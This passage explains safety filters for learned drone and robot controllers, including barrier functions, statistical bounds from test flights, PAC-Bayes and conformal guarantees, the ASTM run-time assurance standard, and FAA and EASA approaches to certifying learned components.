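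On a real ground robot that could steer but not stop, both learned filters completed all ten trials, compared with seven for the best planner without a filter. The barrier value occasionally became slightly negative, possibly because of sensor noise or errors in the motion model, but an extra margin around the obstacles prevented contact. Derajić also ran the drone's barrier on a Crazyflie that spun to scan its surroundings with four laser sensors. The drone avoided the obstacles, but he presents the flight as a demonstration, not a statistical test.

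Derajić trains a barrier for a single moving obstacle, based on its motion relative to the robot, then uses one copy per obstacle and combines them with a smooth minimum. This reduces preparation time from tens of hours to minutes and works for any number of obstacles. But combining valid barriers does not necessarily produce a valid one, because a robot that can avoid each obstacle separately may be unable to avoid them all at once.

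### A learned barrier that did not transfer

*Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a learned barrier failed after the scene changed. The simulated car cannot stop and has to steer past obstacles using camera images. A learned predictor, or *world model*, compresses each image into a list of numbers and forecasts how that list will change. A neural barrier then estimates from this list whether the car is in a safe state.

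With two obstacles, as in training, the neural barrier succeeded in every trial. The group then switched to one obstacle and retrained the world model and the *failure function*, which determines which states count as collisions, but not the barrier. The barrier's success rate fell to 11 per cent, even with fewer obstacles. Retraining may have changed what the numbers in the list mean, so the test does not show how much of the fall came from the scene itself. Derajić's barrier does not have this weakness because it uses distances in metres, which mean the same thing in every forest.

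Knoedler and colleagues' own filter simulates a fallback manoeuvre and records the worst moment, as the policy-based barriers described earlier do, rather than training a barrier. It also tries several commands for one step, simulates the fallback after each, and uses the results to estimate which mixture of commands would satisfy the barrier condition. Near the border of the safe set, it gradually replaces that mixture with the fallback command.

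This filter succeeded in 95 per cent of trials with two obstacles and 94 per cent with one. In the familiar scene, it succeeded less often than the neural barrier and changed the commands about four times as much on average. After the scene changed, it used the retrained world model and failure function, but had no barrier to retrain. Its guarantee holds only if the predictor is right, and covers only the moments in the simulated period when the simulation checks the state.

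Simulation during operation also takes time. On a real robot arm that had to avoid knocking over a cereal box, the filter simulated 50 possible disturbances for each of nine commands and for the current state. One correction took 45 milliseconds on average and 66 at worst. A drone flying at 7 metres per second would travel 46 centimetres during the slowest correction.

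## What trials can show, and what aviation authorities ask for

A drone that completes 100 flights without a collision may still crash on almost 3 per cent of its flights. If each flight independently ends in a collision with probability p, the probability of 100 flights without a collision is (1 − p)^100. For p = 3 per cent this is 4.8 per cent, so about 1 in 21 such drones would pass a 100-flight test.

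Statisticians summarise a clean record with a *95 per cent confidence bound*, the collision rate at which that record would have a probability of only 5 per cent. For n flights without a collision, the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. For 100 flights it is 2.95 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 flights without a collision, or about 4,740 flights if one of them ends in a collision. At five minutes each, 2,995 flights would take 250 hours.

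### Collision counts in the crowded field

A test with at least one collision also rules out very low rates. The lower limit for one collision in 100 flights is the rate at which one or more collisions would occur in only 2.5 per cent of such tests. The upper limit is the rate at which one or none would occur in only 2.5 per cent of them. For the filtered flights of Naeem and Haque, the calculation gives these ranges:

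| Configuration | Collisions | Collision rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Full filter, fixed goal | 1 in 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Full filter, moving goal | 2 in 100 | 0.24% to 7.0% |
| Full filter, both tests | 3 in 200 | 0.31% to 4.3% |
| No speed limit, both tests | 0 in 200 | up to 1.5% |

These counts are too small to show that the full filter reduced collisions. The policy alone, making ten decisions per second, collided 7 times in 200 flights, compared with 3 times with the filter. If the filter had no effect on collisions, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. An experiment would need about 950 flights per configuration to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall in the collision rate from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent.

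Chance cannot explain the larger differences in the same tests, such as the rise in successful flights from 73 to 99 with a fixed goal.

### When the flights are not independent or not alike

The formulas assume that test flights are independent and come from the same distribution as flights in later use. Repeated flights in the same place are less likely to be independent. The filtered policy of Zhang, Lei and colleagues succeeded in all 400 flights at 5 metres per second, which would put the failure rate below 0.75 per cent if the flights were independent. But they took place in only eight scenes. If the scene alone decided the outcome, the test would amount to eight trials, and the bound would be 31 per cent.

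Transfer to a harder environment breaks the second assumption. When the same system flew at the same speed in more difficult scenes, 10 of 40 flights failed. The earlier 400 successes were evidence about scenes like the original eight, and the more difficult scenes were different.

Even a small change in the mix of situations can make a bound useless. Suppose a drone has flown 100 times without a collision at sites with no overhead wires, and one flight in ten at the new site meets a wire. The tests support a bound of 3 per cent on the collision rate for flights without wires, but they included no wires, so the drone might hit every one. Its overall collision rate could be as high as 12.7 per cent.

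Ten million flights in the original simulator would establish the collision rate there very precisely, but the rate at the real site would remain unknown. An engineer who changes the filter after a collision has to restart the count of test flights, because the earlier flights tested a different system.

### A bound for environments the policy has not seen

Counting clean flights works only for a policy that was fixed before the test. If the policy trained in the same environments, its record there may overstate its performance elsewhere. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) corrects for this with a result from machine-learning theory. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

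They assume that the training environments E₁, …, E_N are independent draws from some distribution, which nobody has to know. An environment can include anything outside the robot, such as the obstacles or the wind. Each flight has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training produces a probability distribution P over policies instead of a single one, and the drone draws its policy from P. In a standard form, the PAC-Bayes inequality is

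C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

with these terms:

- C(P) is the average cost in new environments from the same distribution.
- Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the N training environments.
- P₀ is a distribution over policies that the engineer chooses before seeing those environments.
- KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P away from P₀. It is zero if they are equal.
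- δ is the permitted probability that the training environments happen to be so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

A policy tailored closely to its training environments has a low Ĉ(P) but a large divergence. Majumdar and colleagues therefore train by minimising the whole right-hand side of the bound.

A tighter version compares the two costs directly. With c = (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/N, the average cost in new environments is at most the largest q for which

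Ĉ ln(Ĉ/q) + (1 − Ĉ) ln((1 − Ĉ)/(1 − q)) ≤ c

Suppose N = 1,000, δ = 0.01, the divergence is 10 and the training cost is 8 per cent. The square-root formula guarantees an average cost of at most 17.7 per cent in new environments, and the tighter version guarantees at most 14.3 per cent.

Majumdar and colleagues applied the method to obstacle avoidance with a Parrot Swing, a cross between a quadrotor and a fixed-wing aircraft. Using 1,000 simulated training environments, they obtained a guarantee that, on average, at least 88.6 per cent of flights in new environments would be collision-free. They then flew the real drone among obstacles in a netted area, with a simulated depth sensor, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

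The results of the real flights fit the guarantee but barely test it, because 18 successes in 20 are consistent with any success rate from 68 to 99 per cent. The bound also came from simulated flights, so it applies to the real drone only as far as the simulator reproduces the drone's behaviour. A guarantee of 88.6 per cent still allows a collision on about one flight in nine.

An engineer could apply the method to a policy combined with a safety filter, because the inequality applies to the two together as a single controller. If the cost function counted every failed flight, the bound would also cover flights in which the filter leaves the drone stuck in front of an obstacle, which the barrier theorem doesn't cover.

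Majumdar and colleagues extend their approach to environments drawn from a different distribution, but any such extension needs a limit on how much the two distributions differ. For instance, if all but 10 per cent of the situations at the new site follow the old distribution, the average cost can rise by at most 10 percentage points. An engineer planning a move to an unfamiliar forest would have to justify the 10 per cent figure and could not get it from the training data.

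### Margins from past errors

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a margin for the next case. An engineer could fly n calibration flights and record the largest error in the filter's estimate of obstacle positions on each one. To cover the next flight with probability at least 1 − ε, the engineer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

(n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

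With 99 calibration flights and ε = 5 per cent, this is the 95th smallest value. If it is 30 centimetres, the engineer adds 30 centimetres to the required clearance d. Covering 99.9 per cent of flights takes at least 999 calibration flights.

The method needs no model of how the errors arise, but the calibration flights and the next flight must be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Moving to a darker or denser site breaks this condition. The new margin can also break it, because a drone that keeps farther from obstacles flies different routes and sees obstacles from different places. The calibration flights should therefore use a margin close to the final one.

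### What a frequency says and what a proof says

PAC-Bayes and conformal bounds put an upper limit on how often flights fail, whatever the cause, but only for flights like those in the data. The barrier proof covers every flight that meets its five conditions. If the new forest is twice as dense, the statistical bounds no longer apply, even if the drone flies perfectly, but the barrier proof still does as long as its conditions hold.

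The proof doesn't give the probability that its conditions will hold, but trials can help estimate it. If h describes every hazard, a collision can happen only on a flight where at least one condition fails. So if each of the five conditions fails on at most 1 flight in 100, the drone collides on at most 5 flights in 100, even if the failures are related. Engineers can also learn from failures that cause no collision, which a count of successful flights would miss. The four FastBridge flights had no collisions, but according to their logs the drone was outside its certified set at 2.8 per cent of control steps.

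### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Before approving an aircraft, an aviation authority traditionally expects the manufacturer to trace every piece of flight software back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. Run-time assurance is meant to get around this problem by limiting what the network can make the aircraft do during flight.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s to back up an experimental controller with a simple, reliable one. The experimental controller runs as long as the system remains in a region from which the simple one can recover. A Lyapunov function V can define that region because V never rises under the simple controller, so the system stays inside if it switches to that controller before V reaches a chosen value.

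ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the idea into an aviation standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). It revised the standard in 2021 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the German Aerospace Center and Boeing, discuss the reasoning behind the revision.

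The standard calls the unproven part the *complex function*. This can be a learned policy or any other component that has not gone through accepted aviation development methods. Four *assured* components surround it, for which the designer must have enough evidence of careful development:

- The input manager checks sensor data before the other components use it.
- The safety monitor watches for behaviour that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits.
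- The recovery function provides a safe alternative command.
- The switch sends on the command from whichever source the monitor selects.

One example in the standard is automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force uses on F-16 fighters. In this example, the complex function is the human pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

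A braking manoeuvre like the one in FastBridge fits this structure well. A quadratic program fits less well, because it blends the policy's command with the safety condition instead of switching between two sources. Under the standard, the recovery function may accept only assured data, but the program takes the unassured policy's command as an input. A designer might argue that the input manager has checked that command, or that the constraints make its origin irrelevant. ASTM expects users to adapt the architecture, but the designer would still have to persuade the authority.

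Under the standard, designers should also prevent frequent switching between the policy and the recovery function, and keep the rate of false alarms acceptable. They should not use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. A drone that stays under the recovery function indefinitely still counts as safe, so the standard, like the barrier theorem, allows deadlock.

### Where the monitor's protection ends

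F3269-21 requires a designer to calculate the system's *coverage*, the set of operating points at which a monitor can reliably detect trouble and a recovery function can reliably deal with it. The standard bounds the aircraft's behaviour only within this set, and the designer must ensure that nobody uses the system outside it.

With the delay and braking rate assumed earlier for the forest drone, a drone that sees 7 metres ahead can stop in time from about 8 metres per second. If fog cuts the view to 3 metres, the limit falls to 5.1 metres per second. Fog therefore puts a flight at 7 metres per second outside the coverage, even though the same policy, filter and drone would be inside it at that speed on a clear day.

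Engineers can use coverage to check precisely whether a safety filter's safety argument still holds at a new site. If the site's conditions fall within the calculated coverage, the argument holds even if the policy has never flown there. If the site has worse visibility, stronger wind or faster obstacles than the calculation allowed for, the designer has to repeat the calculation before the drone flies there.

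### Learned components in American and European rules

In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It distinguishes *learned* systems, which stay fixed during operation, from *learning* systems, which continue to change. A policy that is trained and then frozen before flight is a learned system. The Crazyflie in *Neural Barriers* was a learning system, because it updated its disturbance model from its most recent minute of flight. The FAA gave assurance of learning systems a lower priority and expected it to remain a research topic for more than three years.

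The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, because they require an aircraft system to do its job without unacceptable hazards but do not specify how it must work. According to the roadmap, however, the existing software and hardware guidance for showing that a system meets these requirements is "not adequate to address learned AI implementations", mainly because engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning likewise states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

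The roadmap treats run-time assurance as a research topic, not an accepted solution, and asks three questions about it. Barrier filters have partial answers:

- Was the model used for monitoring designed correctly? For a barrier filter, this means showing that f, g and h match the drone and its surroundings.
- If the backup can guarantee safe performance, why not use it all the time? A braking manoeuvre can keep a drone safe but cannot fly it to its destination.
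- How confident can the authority be in the backup's guarantee? The barrier theorem has no answer, so the applicant needs evidence about how often its conditions hold.

The FAA wants to gain experience with low-risk aircraft first. Each aircraft system has one of five design assurance levels, from A, the strictest, to E. For small drones, the roadmap suggests level D may be enough even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. The FAA planned to publish position papers in early 2026 on particular uses of machine learning, but set no date for general guidance.

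Research for more critical systems continues. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a project that ended in 2024, includes run-time assurance among the methods it assesses. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the Overarching Properties method to a system at the strictest assurance level. An applicant using this method argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system carries it out correctly, and that nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm. The FAA considers the third claim the hardest to support for machine learning.

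In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI systems into levels by their relationship to the human user. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone that crosses a forest by itself would probably count as Level 3.

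EASA's guidance for such a drone was still a draft in September. The agency published a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to the consultation notice (EASA, 2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 to the earlier guidance. It is therefore the first to address both how most policies discussed here are trained and how independently they operate.

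Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026.

In its September paper, EASA asks applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. The paper does not discuss safety filters by name, but a filter's records of its interventions could help applicants answer, because a policy may need correcting more often in unfamiliar surroundings.

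### What an applicant would have to show

A company that wanted approval for a learned policy behind a barrier filter could use the theorem as one part of its case. The ASTM standard and the two authorities' documents point to several other things it would have to show:

1. The operating domain. EASA asks for its boundaries and for uses the system is not meant for. For a drone, these would include speed, wind, light, visibility, and the size and speed of obstacles. The FAA expects the developer to consider the full range of conditions over the product's life before approval. *Zero-shot transfer* is therefore no exemption, since a new site either lies within the approved domain or needs a new assessment.

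2. Sensor integrity. The input manager has to check all data for consistency and report their accuracy, update rate and delay. A filter that gets obstacle positions from a neural network relies on a second complex function. The designer would have to bound that network's errors or check its output against an independent sensor.

3. Software and hardware assurance. The filter, its solver and the computer they run on need evidence that matches their assurance level. This includes the longest time a correction can take and what happens if the solver finds no solution. A hand-written barrier with a few constraints is a good candidate for such a review. A learned barrier like Derajić's is itself a neural network, so it would bring back the problem that the filter was supposed to solve. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), existing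 standards such as DO-178, which covers aviation software, are insufficient for AI-based systems because engineers develop these from data instead of requirements.

4. Recovery in time. The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and must avoid dangerous jolts when control changes hands. For the drone that brakes to a hover, that means timing the real vehicle in the worst permitted wind and with the heaviest permitted load.

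5. Failure rates. The barrier theorem does not cover a broken motor, a flat battery or a frozen computer, so the safety assessment must add them. Flight tests alone cannot demonstrate very low rates. A collision rate of 1 in 1,000 six-minute flights equals one per 100 flight hours. Supporting a rate of one per million hours would take about 3 million hours without a collision, or 342 years of continuous flight by one drone. An applicant would have to combine analysis, component tests, simulation and flight trials, then continue to count failures after the drone enters service.
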